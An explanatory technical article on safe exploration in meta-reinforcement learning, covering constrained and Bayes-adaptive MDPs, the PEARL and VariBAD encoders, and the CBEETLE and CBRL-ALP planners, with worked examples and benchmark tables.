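# Safe exploration while inferring the task in context-based and Bayes-adaptive meta-reinforcement learning

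## Hidden tasks, beliefs and safety costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in an environment. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on many related environments, called tasks, so that it can adapt to a new one within a few attempts. The agent isn't told which task it is in and has to infer it from what happens when it acts. Safe exploration aims to keep an agent from doing harm while it is still learning, but in meta-RL the actions that would distinguish one task from another can be the same ones that cause harm. For example, a delivery robot can learn how much grip a wet floor offers by braking hard on it, but if there is too little grip, the robot will crash.

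*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) illustrates the setting with a robot chef. Every kitchen has its own layout and appliances, and the pots are hidden in cupboards. A robot that learned from scratch in a customer's home would be slow and possibly dangerous, since it would act largely at random early in training. With meta-RL, the robot does the slow learning beforehand in many practice kitchens, in simulation or under supervision, and then has to learn only what is different about the customer's kitchen. The survey presents this as an aspiration, and actual experiments mostly involve simpler problems, such as simulated robots that must run in an unknown direction.

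### Rewards, costs and the price of a cost

The standard mathematical description of a single task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from one state to another after an action, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states and a horizon $T$, the number of steps in an episode. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

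$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Harm has no place of its own in this formula. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something breaks, but would have to guess beforehand how large a penalty leads to a tolerable amount of breakage. A constrained MDP keeps the two apart. It adds a second signal, the cost $c_t$, and a budget $d$, and asks for

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}c_t\Big]\le d.$$

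The constraint applies to the average cost over runs. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05, a policy that falls in one run out of twenty complies. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) object to this formulation in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* because it allows an agent to violate a safety requirement in particular states as long as the expected cost stays low.

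The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price on cost. That price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and it turns the constrained problem into

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

A change of behaviour that adds 3 reward and 1 expected cost is worth making at $\lambda=2$ but not at $\lambda=5$. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ while the expected cost is over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is under budget. The designer therefore chooses the budget, which has a meaning outside the algorithm, and training finds the matching $\lambda$. Li and colleagues use an alternating update of this kind, called a primal-dual update, in their algorithm, although they constrain a learned estimate of the chance of staying safe rather than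 a total of costs.

Many of these algorithms train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic predicts how much reward will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy, usually written $Q(s,a)$. Training adjusts the critic until its prediction at one step matches the reward received plus its own discounted prediction at the next step, and shifts the actor towards actions with high predicted values. Replacing reward with cost gives a cost critic. In a single known MDP, such a critic needs only the state and action as input. These are not enough when there are several possible tasks, because the same action in the same state can be harmless in one task and disastrous in another.

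### Why the task is hidden

Meta-RL has two nested loops. In the outer loop, meta-training, an algorithm draws tasks from a distribution $p(M)$, runs the agent on each and adjusts the agent's parameters to improve how it learns. In the inner loop, adaptation, the agent fits its behaviour to a single task. The tasks usually share their states and actions but differ in rewards, dynamics or where an episode starts. They can also differ in what is dangerous, as in Li and colleagues' formulation, where every task has its own safety constraint.

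How adaptation is scored affects safety. Some applications allow a few free episodes of exploration and count only the reward earned afterwards, while others count reward from the first step. Beck and colleagues point out that a free period encourages the agent to take more risks. A robot can still do real damage during this period, such as breaking a cupboard door, so work on safe exploration counts costs incurred during adaptation as well as after it.

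In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), the agent is not given a description of a new task at test time, unlike in the neighbouring field of multi-task RL, where a true description reduces the problem to ordinary RL with one more input. Beck and colleagues formalise the meta-RL setting as a partially observable MDP, a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The hidden part here is the identity of the task, which stays fixed for the whole encounter. The agent sees the physical state, its own last action and the reward that followed. The reward is evidence about the task because the reward function is among the unknowns.

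Gradient-based methods, of which the best known is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), adapt to a new task by collecting some episodes and then taking a few steps of gradient descent on the policy's weights. Context-based methods keep the weights fixed and feed the context, the record of states, actions, rewards and costs so far, into a network whose output steers the policy. A context-based agent can change its behaviour after a single step, so it could in principle become more cautious at the first sign of danger, whereas a method that needs a complete episode of data would have to finish the episode first.

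### The belief and its update

The exact way to summarise a context is a belief, a probability distribution $b_t(M)$ over tasks given everything observed up to step $t$. It starts at the prior, the frequency with which each task occurs in the family. After action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the agent observes a reward, a cost and a new state, and Bayes' rule gives the next belief:

$$b_{t+1}(M)=\frac{P_M(s_{t+1},r_t,c_t\mid s_t,a_t)\;b_t(M)}{\sum_{M'}P_{M'}(s_{t+1},r_t,c_t\mid s_t,a_t)\;b_t(M')}.$$

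The numerator is the old probability of a task times the probability of the observation under that task, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1. If the observation was three times as likely under task A as under task B, the odds of A against B triple. If it was equally likely under both, the odds don't change. An agent that only takes actions with the same outcome in every task will therefore never learn which task it faces.

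*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates belief updating with a small grid. A goal lies in one of $n$ cells, all equally likely, and the agent finds out whether a cell holds the goal by stepping on it. If the first cell it checks is empty, that cell's probability drops to zero and each of the others rises from $1/n$ to $1/(n-1)$. When the unknowns are transition probabilities among a finite set of states, the belief can be a table of counts, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. Each observed transition adds one to an entry, and the estimated probability of a transition is its count divided by the total for that state and action.

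An agent's belief about its task covers only one of two kinds of uncertainty. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, describe an automated taxi that starts the day without knowing which roads are busy. It can learn this by driving around, but traffic lights will still delay it at random. Uncertainty about the task ("epistemic") shrinks with experience, while chance within the task ("aleatoric") remains. Both can produce a bad outcome, but only epistemic uncertainty gives the agent a reason to explore.

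### Planning with the belief as part of the state

The physical state and the belief together form the information state $(s_t,b_t)$, sometimes called a hyper-state. It contains everything from the past that matters for choosing the next action, so a decision problem with a hidden task can be treated as an ordinary MDP whose states are information states. This larger problem is the Bayes-adaptive MDP. *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002), a doctoral dissertation on how to compute solutions to it, described the search for the best way to learn as a sort of "meta-problem", in which a strategy is optimal relative to the distribution of environments that the agent is likely to meet.

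Rewards and transitions in the Bayes-adaptive MDP are averages over the belief, and the belief itself moves by Bayes' rule. Its optimal value function satisfies

$$V(s,b)=\max_a\;\sum_M b(M)\sum_{s',r,c}P_M(s',r,c\mid s,a)\,\big[\,r+\gamma\,V(s',b')\,\big],$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the observation $(s',r,c)$. A policy that attains this maximum is Bayes-optimal. From outside it looks adaptive, since it does different things in the same physical state at different times. As a function of the information state it is fixed.

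The equation also shows when such a policy explores. It contains no bonus for information, so a change in belief has value only through the term $V(s',b')$, when what the agent has learned will lead it to act better later. If two tasks call for the same behaviour, telling them apart has no value. As Zintgraf and colleagues put it, the policy reduces its uncertainty "only insofar as" this raises expected return within the horizon. The value of exploring therefore depends heavily on how much time is left. An hour spent mapping a kitchen can be worthwhile before a year of cooking, but not before a single meal.

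The $r$ inside the brackets is reward alone, so exploration that is optimal in the usual sense does not account for safety costs. If two tasks have the same best route for reward but one has a hazard beside that route, an agent that maximises this $V$ has no incentive to find out which task it is in.

Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, called the general problem of solving the equation exactly intractable. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, if any state can follow any other, the number of reachable information states after $t$ steps is the number of physical states to the power $t$. Ten states and ten steps already give ten billion, so exact planning is feasible only for toy problems. Even the belief update is impractical when the tasks are physical simulations with continuous states, because nobody can write down $P_M$ for each task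 and sum over all the possibilities.

Posterior sampling is a common shortcut. The agent draws one task from its belief, acts for an episode as if that task were the true one, updates the belief with what it saw and draws again. It only has to solve an ordinary MDP for each draw, but it explores inefficiently. In the grid, the agent picks a cell where the goal might be, walks straight there, and then sets off for another randomly drawn cell, often back across ground it has already covered. A Bayes-optimal agent would search the remaining cells in an efficient order.

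### Two learned approximations

Two methods from 2019 replaced the exact belief with a neural network that learns to produce an approximate one. Both are old by the field's standards, but they matter here because much of the later work on safety builds on one or the other. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field's development up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, describes PEARL, one of the two, as a landmark and a frequent benchmark. Li and colleagues adopted PEARL's encoder design as recently as 2026.

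PEARL (probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL) comes from Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. It represents a task by a latent variable $z$, a short vector of numbers whose meaning the network settles during training. The encoder takes each transition in the context (state, action, reward, next state) separately and outputs a Gaussian distribution over $z$, with a mean and a variance. It then multiplies these Gaussians together:

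$$q(z\mid h_t)\;\propto\;\prod_{n}\mathcal{N}\big(z;\,\mu_n,\sigma_n^2\big),$$

where $h_t$ is the context and $n$ runs over its transitions. The product is again a Gaussian. Its mean is an average of the $\mu_n$ in which the confident transitions weigh more. The order of the transitions makes no difference, which is reasonable, since in a fixed MDP a transition is equally good evidence whenever it occurs. A less welcome property is that a product of Gaussians gets narrower with every factor, even when the factors disagree with each other.

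In a new task, PEARL starts with an empty context, so it draws $z$ from a standard Gaussian prior. It runs its policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ with that $z$ for a complete episode, adds the episode to the context, computes a new Gaussian from the context, draws a fresh $z$ and runs again. Rakelly and colleagues describe this as sampling a hypothesis about the task and trying it out, and it is in effect a learned version of posterior sampling. Their ablation shows that the randomness matters. A variant that replaced the distribution with a single fixed estimate could not solve a navigation problem where reward appears only close to an unknown goal.

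During meta-training, the critic takes $z$ as an input, and the gradient of its prediction error flows back through $z$ into the encoder, which learns to keep whatever helps predict future reward. A penalty on the distance between $q(z\mid h_t)$ and the prior discourages the encoder from keeping anything else. Rakelly and colleagues found that training the encoder through the critic worked better than training it to reconstruct states and rewards. They also trained the encoder only on recently collected data, while the actor and critic reused everything in memory. Because of this reuse, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less meta-training data than earlier methods on six simulated locomotion benchmarks.

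VariBAD (variational Bayes-adaptive deep RL) aims at the Bayes-adaptive MDP itself. Its encoder is a recurrent network, one that reads the context a step at a time and carries a memory forward. After every step it outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over the latent variable. A second network, the decoder, receives a draw of $z$ and has to predict the transitions and rewards of the whole trajectory, including the part that the agent has not yet reached. That is possible in meta-training because the complete trajectory is already on file, and it forces $z$ to carry information about places the agent has yet to visit. At each step $t$ the two networks maximise

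$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid h_t)}\big[\log p(h_H\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid h_t)\,\|\,q(z\mid h_{t-1})\big),$$

where $h_H$ is the full trajectory. The left-hand term rewards accurate prediction. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another, so the right-hand term charges the encoder for moving its belief from one step to the next without good cause, much as Bayes' rule makes yesterday's posterior today's prior. In the locomotion experiments Zintgraf and colleagues dropped the prediction of transitions and kept only rewards, because this performed better even on a walking robot whose dynamics varied from task to task.

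The policy receives the physical state and the mean and spread of the Gaussian, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximize reward over the whole encounter. It can therefore learn to act differently depending on how wide the spread is. At test time the decoder is not used and the weights stay fixed, so the policy adapts only through the changing belief.

Zintgraf and colleagues could program the exact solutions for the grid and use them for comparison. From the second episode on, the Bayes-optimal searcher matched an agent that knew the goal. VariBAD did so from the third, and posterior sampling took six episodes. VariBAD found the exactly optimal search in only 4 of 20 training runs, though the other runs came very close. On simulated robots that had to run in an unknown direction or at an unknown speed, VariBAD adapted within the first episode. So did RL², an older method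 in which a recurrent policy learns from reward alone, without a decoder. PEARL began to perform well in the third episode and could spend the first two running the wrong way. The comparison somewhat favors VariBAD, since PEARL was not designed to maximize reward within a single episode and needed far less data in meta-training.

The main difference for safety is whether the policy receives the uncertainty about the task. PEARL's policy receives one value of $z$, which does not show whether the Gaussian it came from was narrow or wide, so an agent that is almost sure of its task can receive the same input as one that is guessing. VariBAD's policy receives the width of the Gaussian. Neither method includes a cost signal, however, and an encoder that learns only from rewards is not trained to separate two tasks that differ only in what is dangerous. Li and colleagues address this by adding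 the safety signal to the context and training a PEARL-style encoder on the errors of both a safety critic and the reward critic.

### A bridge that may be rotten

For example, an agent has to get across a river, and the bridge is sound with probability 0.8 and rotten with probability 0.2. These are the two possible tasks, and the agent cannot see which one it faces. Crossing the bridge earns 10 if it is sound. If it is rotten, crossing earns nothing and causes a fall, which has a safety cost of 1. A detour by road earns 4 and is always safe. The agent can also test the bridge first. Testing reduces its reward by 1 and reveals the bridge's condition, but testing a rotten bridge causes a fall with probability 0.1. After testing, the agent crosses if the bridge is sound and takes the detour if it is rotten, whether or not it fell.

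Crossing at once has an expected reward of $0.8\times10=8$ and an expected cost of $0.2\times1=0.2$. Testing has an expected reward of $0.8\times10+0.2\times4-1=7.8$, and its only danger is a fall during the test, so its expected cost is $0.2\times0.1=0.02$.

| Plan | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 8 | 0.2 |
| Test first, then cross or detour | 7.8 | 0.02 |
| Detour | 4 | 0 |

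An agent that maximises reward crosses without testing. Knowing the condition of the bridge beforehand would raise its expected reward by 0.8, to $0.8\times10+0.2\times4=8.8$, but the test reduces reward by 1. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore declines the test, even though it would fully reveal the task.

The best choice depends on $p$, the probability the agent assigns to the bridge being sound. Crossing is worth $10p$, testing $3+6p$ and the detour 4, so testing is best when $p$ is between 1/6 and 3/4. Below that range the bridge is so likely to be rotten that the agent should take the detour, and above it the agent is confident enough to cross without testing. The agent's current belief of 0.8 is just above the upper limit.

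An agent that uses posterior sampling never tests the bridge, whatever its belief. With probability 0.8 it draws "sound" and crosses, and otherwise it draws "rotten" and takes the detour. It treats the sampled condition as certain, so a test looks like a pure loss. Its expected reward is $0.8\times8+0.2\times4=7.2$ and its expected cost is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. The Bayes-optimal agent earns more but also falls more often, so better reasoning about uncertainty does not necessarily make an agent safer.

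Crossing at once earns the agent 0.2 more reward than testing, but at ten times the expected cost. Whether that is acceptable depends on what safety means for an agent that does not know its task. Definitions in the literature include a limit on cost averaged over the possible tasks, a limit on danger at each belief the agent may come to hold, and a plan that gives extra weight to the worse task.

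## Limiting average cost across possible tasks

The first definition adds a cost limit to the standard Bayes-adaptive MDP. The agent may explore freely as long as its total cost, averaged over the tasks it might be facing and the randomness within each task, stays within a fixed limit. Li and colleagues reject this approach, and they classify most existing work on safe meta-RL under it.

Early advocates of limiting average cost mostly had gradual harms in mind. *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and Poupart, 2012) gives the examples of a robot that needs an expensive rescue if it wanders too far from its recharging station, and a route recommender that has to learn travel times while limiting tolls. A designer might reasonably pay some tolls to find a faster road. Because this rule restricts exploration only through cost, an agent may freely explore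 a region it knows nothing about if the cost of doing so is low.

A limit on average cost can still allow very high costs in some cases. Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, considered bounding the actual cost instead but decided against it. A robot can rarely rule out a crash, so such a bound would leave either no acceptable policy or only very cautious ones. They suggest assigning a cost of 1 to entering a disastrous state and 0 to everything else. If the episode ends at the first disaster and there is no discounting, the expected total cost equals the probability of disaster, so the budget limits that probability. This is a reasonable response to demands for absolute safety, but the limit applies to the average across tasks, so the probability of disaster in a particular task can still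 exceed it.

Kim and his co-authors mention two stricter options, which keep the actual cost under the limit either with certainty or with a chosen probability. They limit the average cost instead, mainly because the optimisation then needs less computation.

### The unknown task as part of the state

The derivation starts from a constrained MDP in which the agent knows the states, actions, rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities. Let $\theta_a^{ss'}$ be the unknown probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The full collection of these numbers, $\theta$, identifies the task. Pairing it with the physical state gives a hyperstate $(s,\theta)$, which moves according to

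$$P\big((s',\theta')\mid(s,\theta),a\big)=\begin{cases}\theta_a^{ss'} & \text{if }\theta'=\theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is again a partially observable MDP in which the task is hidden, and adding a cost function $C(s,a)$ and a budget $d$ makes it a constrained one. This step is attractive because it turns learning into planning, so any solver for constrained partially observable MDPs applies, at least in principle.

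The belief over $\theta$ is the table of counts mentioned earlier, or formally a product of Dirichlet distributions, one for each state and action. A Dirichlet is a distribution over probabilities, and one row of counts describes it completely. If a move can either succeed or slip and the agent starts with a count of 1 for each, then after eight successes and two slips it estimates the slip probability as 3/12, or 0.25. Without further assumptions, the table has an entry for every combination of state, action and next state. A problem with five states and two actions needs 50 entries, and one with 264 states and five actions needs almost 350,000.

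Replacing the hidden $\theta$ with the belief $b$ gives information states $(s,b)$, and the result is the constrained Bayes-adaptive MDP. One can write its solution as a linear program, the problem of maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are occupancies $y(s,b,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in information state $(s,b)$:

$$\max_{y\ge0}\;\sum_{s,b,a}R(s,a)\,y(s,b,a)$$

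subject to

$$\sum_{a'}y(s',b',a')=\mathbf 1\{(s',b')=(s_0,b_0)\}+\gamma\sum_{s,b,a}P(s',b'\mid s,b,a)\,y(s,b,a)\quad\text{for all }(s',b'),$$

$$\sum_{s,b,a}C(s,a)\,y(s,b,a)\le d.$$

The middle line ensures that the agent acts in an information state only as often as it arrives there, either by starting in it (the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 for the starting information state and 0 for all others) or by coming from another one. The transition probability $P(s',b'\mid s,b,a)$ is the mean of $\theta_a^{ss'}$ under the belief $b$ if $b'$ is $b$ with the matching count raised by 1, and zero otherwise. Normalising $y$ gives the policy, $\pi(a\mid s,b)=y(s,b,a)/\sum_{a'}y(s,b,a')$. If no policy can stay within the limit $d$, the program has no solution.

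Only the last line of the program concerns safety, and it sums cost over every belief the agent might reach. The program's dual is an equivalent problem with one variable for each constraint, and the variable for this line is the multiplier $\lambda$, which weights cost against reward. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary Bayes-adaptive MDP with reward $R(s,a)-\lambda C(s,a)$. The same $\lambda$ applies throughout, so a unit of cost counts equally against reward whatever the agent has learned.

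### The budget still unspent

A planner that works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones needs to know how much cost the agent can still afford at each point. Researchers call this quantity the admissible cost. It starts at the full budget and changes with each action:

$$d_0=d,\qquad d_{t+1}=\frac{d_t-C(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

The subtraction removes the cost already incurred from the budget. The division by $\gamma$ is needed because this formulation discounts costs as well as rewards. A cost one step from now counts for only $\gamma$ times as much today, so the remaining budget allows more cost at that step.

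Suppose that $\gamma=0.95$ and every step costs 1, except waiting at a charger, which is free. An agent that never waits has a total discounted cost of $1/(1-0.95)=20$. If its budget is exactly 20, its admissible cost never changes, since $(20-1)/0.95=20$. If its budget is 18, the admissible cost falls to 17.89 after one step and 17.78 after two, and the decline speeds up. Waiting at the charger for one step instead raises the admissible cost from 18 to 18.95. Waiting for three steps raises it to 20.99, which is enough for the agent to keep moving forever.

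Kim and his co-authors concede in a footnote that a battery that recharges exponentially looks odd. A recharging step with a cost of −1 and no discounting would be more natural, but their program needed the same discount factor for rewards and costs. Discounting costs is a more serious problem for safety, because at $\gamma=0.95$ a crash fifty steps into the run uses only about 8% as much of the budget as an immediate one.

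### Why the best policy may toss a coin

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. A cost budget can make randomising necessary, because the best deterministic policy within the budget may leave part of it unused, while the next better one goes slightly over. Mixing the two uses the budget exactly. In fully observed problems with finitely many states, an optimal policy needs at most one extra action per constraint for this mixing, so with a single budget it needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

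*Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with a hidden state, in which an agent can take an action once, at a cost of 1. At the start, the action is certain to give a reward of 1. With each step of waiting, there is a 10% chance that the opportunity disappears without the agent observing it, after which the action still costs 1 but gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.9 and the budget is 0.95. Acting at once would exceed the budget, so a deterministic agent waits one step, which reduces the discounted cost to 0.9 and the expected reward to $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. A randomising agent acts at once with probability 0.95 and otherwise never acts, so its expected reward and expected cost are both 0.95.

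The randomising agent goes over the budget in every run in which it acts, and the runs in which it does nothing bring the average down. The execution procedure in that 2011 work makes this explicit, because after the coin toss the agent resets its admissible cost from 0.95 to the expected cost of the plan it has drawn, which is either 1 or 0. This is acceptable for an operator with a thousand robots, but it is stranger as a description of how one robot keeps itself safe.

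### CBEETLE

The 2012 algorithm, CBEETLE, extends BEETLE, a 2006 planner for Bayesian reinforcement learning. BEETLE does not handle costs. It stores each candidate plan as a function $\alpha(\theta)$, the total reward the plan would earn if the transition probabilities were $\theta$. Averaging this function over the belief gives the plan's expected reward. CBEETLE stores two functions for each plan, $\alpha_R(\theta)$ for reward and $\alpha_C(\theta)$ for cost.

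Planning improves these pairs at a sample of points, each consisting of a physical state, a table of counts and an admissible cost. At each point, for each action, the algorithm subtracts the action's cost from the admissible cost and divides the result by $\gamma$ to get the remaining budget. It then solves a linear program that jointly selects a mixture of known plans for each possible next state and splits the remaining budget among those states. A second linear program mixes the actions so that expected cost stays within the admissible cost. With one cost function, this mixture contains at most two actions.

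The program need not split the budget evenly between possible next states. If two next states are equally likely and the average cost from there on is limited to 10, the program may allot 20 to one and nothing to the other if that earns more reward. The 2011 algorithm divided the budget in proportion to the probabilities. Moving budget between outcomes makes the policy more efficient, but it also leads to the objection that such policies incur too much cost after bad news.

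CBEETLE uses two approximations to keep the computation manageable. It plans only at the sampled points, and it replaces the functions of $\theta$ with combinations of a fixed set of simpler terms. These functions are polynomials whose number of terms would otherwise grow exponentially with each round of planning.

Kim and colleagues tested it first on a chain of five states. Action 1 moves the agent along the chain and earns 10 at the far end, while action 2 earns 2 anywhere and sends the agent back to the start. With probability 0.2 the agent slips and makes the other action's move. Each use of action 1 costs 1. In the simplest version, "tied", the agent knows everything except the slip probability. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total cost can be at most 100. The averages below come from 200 trials of 1,000 steps, with 95% confidence intervals. The second column gives the best reward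 an agent can get if it knows the slip probability.

| Budget | Reward if slip is known | CBEETLE's reward | CBEETLE's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 354.77 | 354.68 ± 8.57 | 100.00 ± 0 |
| 75 | 325.75 | 287.70 ± 8.17 | 75.05 ± 0.14 |
| 50 | 296.73 | 264.97 ± 7.06 | 49.96 ± 0.09 |
| 25 | 238.95 | 212.19 ± 4.98 | 25.12 ± 0.13 |

A budget of 100 has no effect, and CBEETLE does as well as BEETLE. At the three tighter budgets, CBEETLE meets the limit to within sampling error and earns 11 or 12% less than an agent with full knowledge. When each action has its own unknown slip probability, rewards at budgets of 50 and 25 drop further, to 256.76 and 204.84. Kim and his co-authors left out the version in which the agent knows nothing about the dynamics, because even BEETLE hadn't learned a near-optimal policy in that version.

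The costs match the budgets closely, but the chain is an easy test of safety. Cost depends only on the agent's actions, so the agent can track its total cost exactly without knowing anything about the slip probability. Uncertainty about the task affects how much reward the agent gets for that cost, but hardly affects the danger.

The second problem was a maze on a 6 by 7 grid, with 33 reachable cells and three flags to collect on the way to a goal. Moves fail with probability 0.1, and every action has a cost of 1 except staying at the charger in the starting cell. These costs model the battery from the example above, and the discount factor is again 0.95. With a budget of 20, which never constrains the agent, CBEETLE collected a discounted reward of 1.02. With a budget of 18, it collected 0.93 at a cost of 17.96 ± 0.46. Planning took about twelve hours with the budget of 18 and under three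 hours for unconstrained BEETLE.

The agent saved the difference by going back to the charger. Unconstrained, it usually took the top flag and then either went straight to the goal or picked up the flag on the right first. On a budget of 18, it collected flags in much the same way but returned to the charger and waited there between the first flag and the second. It also visited the charger often before reaching any flag, which Kim and his co-authors attribute to active exploration while it was still very unsure of the dynamics. So the constraint didn't suppress exploration here, but the agent explored in stages and recharged between them.

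They add that CBEETLE can exceed its budget because the simplified functions may misestimate a plan's cost. Their experiments showed no significant violation, but a later comparison did.

### Planning over a sample of beliefs

The linear program for the constrained Bayes-adaptive MDP has infinitely many variables, one for each pair of information state and action, because there are infinitely many possible tables of counts. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, solve it on a finite sample of beliefs $\hat B$, which they collect by running a random policy for fifty steps and keeping the beliefs it passes through.

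Adding a count to a sampled belief usually leads to a belief outside the sample. Poupart and colleagues had met this problem when the hidden part was an ordinary state, and wrote the missing belief as a weighted average of sampled ones, but there is no straightforward way to do this with Dirichlet distributions. Lee and colleagues let the belief "slip" instead. After each observation, the agent computes the correct new belief, then jumps at random to a sampled belief within a distance $\epsilon$ of it, with closer ones more likely. The planner includes these jumps in the transition probabilities and solves the linear program once, before the agent starts. This produces a finite table of situations and action probabilities that the agent can follow with very little computation.

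As a side effect, the sampled beliefs contain only about fifty steps of evidence, so the agent never becomes more certain than that much evidence allows, however long it runs.

The theoretical result bounds the error in the optimal reward:

$$\big|V^*_R-\hat V^*_R\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,(\tau-\tau\gamma+C_{\max})\,R_{\max}}{\tau\,(1-\gamma)^3}\;\epsilon.$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the best expected reward in the true problem under the budget, and $\hat V^*_R$ is the best in the problem with slipping beliefs. $R_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are the largest reward and cost of a single step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon$ is the distance that a belief may slip. The slack $\tau$ is the budget minus the cost of the safest policy. If the budget is 100 and the safest policy has a cost of 30, $\tau$ is 70. The slack appears in the denominator because the weight on cost, $\lambda$, can be as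 high as $R_{\max}/(\tau(1-\gamma))$, and a large weight magnifies any error in predicted cost. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the budget is barely achievable.

The bound is very loose in practice. For the chain with a budget of 25, where always taking action 2 costs nothing, $\tau$ is 25 and the right-hand side is about $495{,}000\,\epsilon$. No policy can collect more than 1,000 in total reward, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.002, on a scale where two completely different beliefs are 2 apart. The bound also applies only to reward and doesn't limit how far the agent's real cost may exceed the budget. For a closely related method, Poupart and colleagues proved that the true expected cost can be above or below the limit. They recommend computing it exactly after planning and, if it is too high, planning again with a lower budget.

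The support for CBRL-ALP, the method of Lee and colleagues, is experimental. On the chain, planning took a few seconds, compared with up to an hour and a half for CBEETLE. With one unknown slip probability and a budget of 25, CBRL-ALP earned a reward of 235.06, close to the 238.95 possible with full knowledge. Most of CBEETLE's loss at that budget was therefore due to its approximations, and very little was due to not knowing the slip probability. With a budget of 100, however, CBRL-ALP earned less than CBEETLE (339.77 against 355.85), perhaps partly because of the cap on its certainty. In the maze with a budget of 18, it earned 0.96 at a cost of 17.92, after 41 minutes of planning.

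In the third problem, an agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff, earning 20 at the goal and losing 10 if it falls. Moves slip off course with probability 0.1. The cliff and the cells next to it cost 2, cells two steps away cost 1, and the rest are free. This problem is more revealing because cost now depends on where the agent ends up, and therefore on the dynamics it is unsure of. "Tied" again means one unknown slip probability shared by all four actions, and "semi" means a separate one for each.

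| Version and budget | CBEETLE's reward | CBEETLE's cost | CBRL-ALP's reward | CBRL-ALP's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, 100 | 121.21 | 91.88 | 166.20 | 64.75 |
| Tied, 50 | 52.98 | 44.41 | 160.89 | 44.72 |
| Tied, 30 | −104.52 | 54.64 | 150.19 | 25.99 |
| Semi, 100 | 51.55 | 91.25 | 161.05 | 51.65 |
| Semi, 50 | −78.80 | 63.03 | 158.44 | 42.28 |
| Semi, 30 | −117.80 | 43.09 | 146.91 | 22.44 |

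CBEETLE exceeded its budget in three of the six cases, once by more than 80%, and also lost a lot of reward in those cases. It had planned with the limit in place but wrongly calculated that its policy met it. CBRL-ALP stayed within budget every time and took a wider detour around the cliff as the budget shrank.

The fourth problem, balancing a pole on a cart, has continuous states, which Lee and his co-authors grouped into 256 representative ones. The cost is the cart's distance from the centre, and the agent loses reward when the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. With budgets of 50, 40 and 30, the real costs were 30.18, 15.99 and 7.03, while the planner had predicted 49.48, 40 and 30. This time the approximation overestimated the costs, so the agent gave up reward to avoid costs it would not have incurred. It let the pole fall more often in order to stay near the centre. The budget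 did not limit falls, which most people would consider the unsafe outcome, because the cost function measured only distance.

### When the costs are unknown too

Both algorithms assume that the agent knows the cost function from the start and has to learn only the transitions. Lee and his co-authors state this explicitly and note that it is common in model-based Bayesian work. *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual justification, that the assumption loses no generality because transitions are much harder to learn than costs or rewards. This is reasonable as a claim about how much data an agent needs in the long run, but it doesn't address safety during exploration, because an agent that doesn't know where the costs are may have to incur one to find out.

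Many meta-learning problems violate the assumption. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* that in navigation and robotics, goals and obstacles differ from task to task, changing both the rewards and the constraints. For example, a robot may know exactly how its wheels respond without knowing which part of the floor is forbidden.

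In principle, the linear program can handle costs that differ between tasks with a simple change, by giving each task $M$ its own cost function $C_M$ and using the belief's average, $\sum_M b(M)\,C_M(s,a)$. This changes what the remaining budget means. The 2011 algorithm of Kim and colleagues, which handles costs that depend on a hidden state, subtracts each action's expected cost from the budget rather than its actual cost. If an action has a one in five chance of causing a cost of 1, the algorithm subtracts 0.2 whether or not the harm occurs. An agent that observes its costs should also learn from them, so counting transitions is no longer enough.

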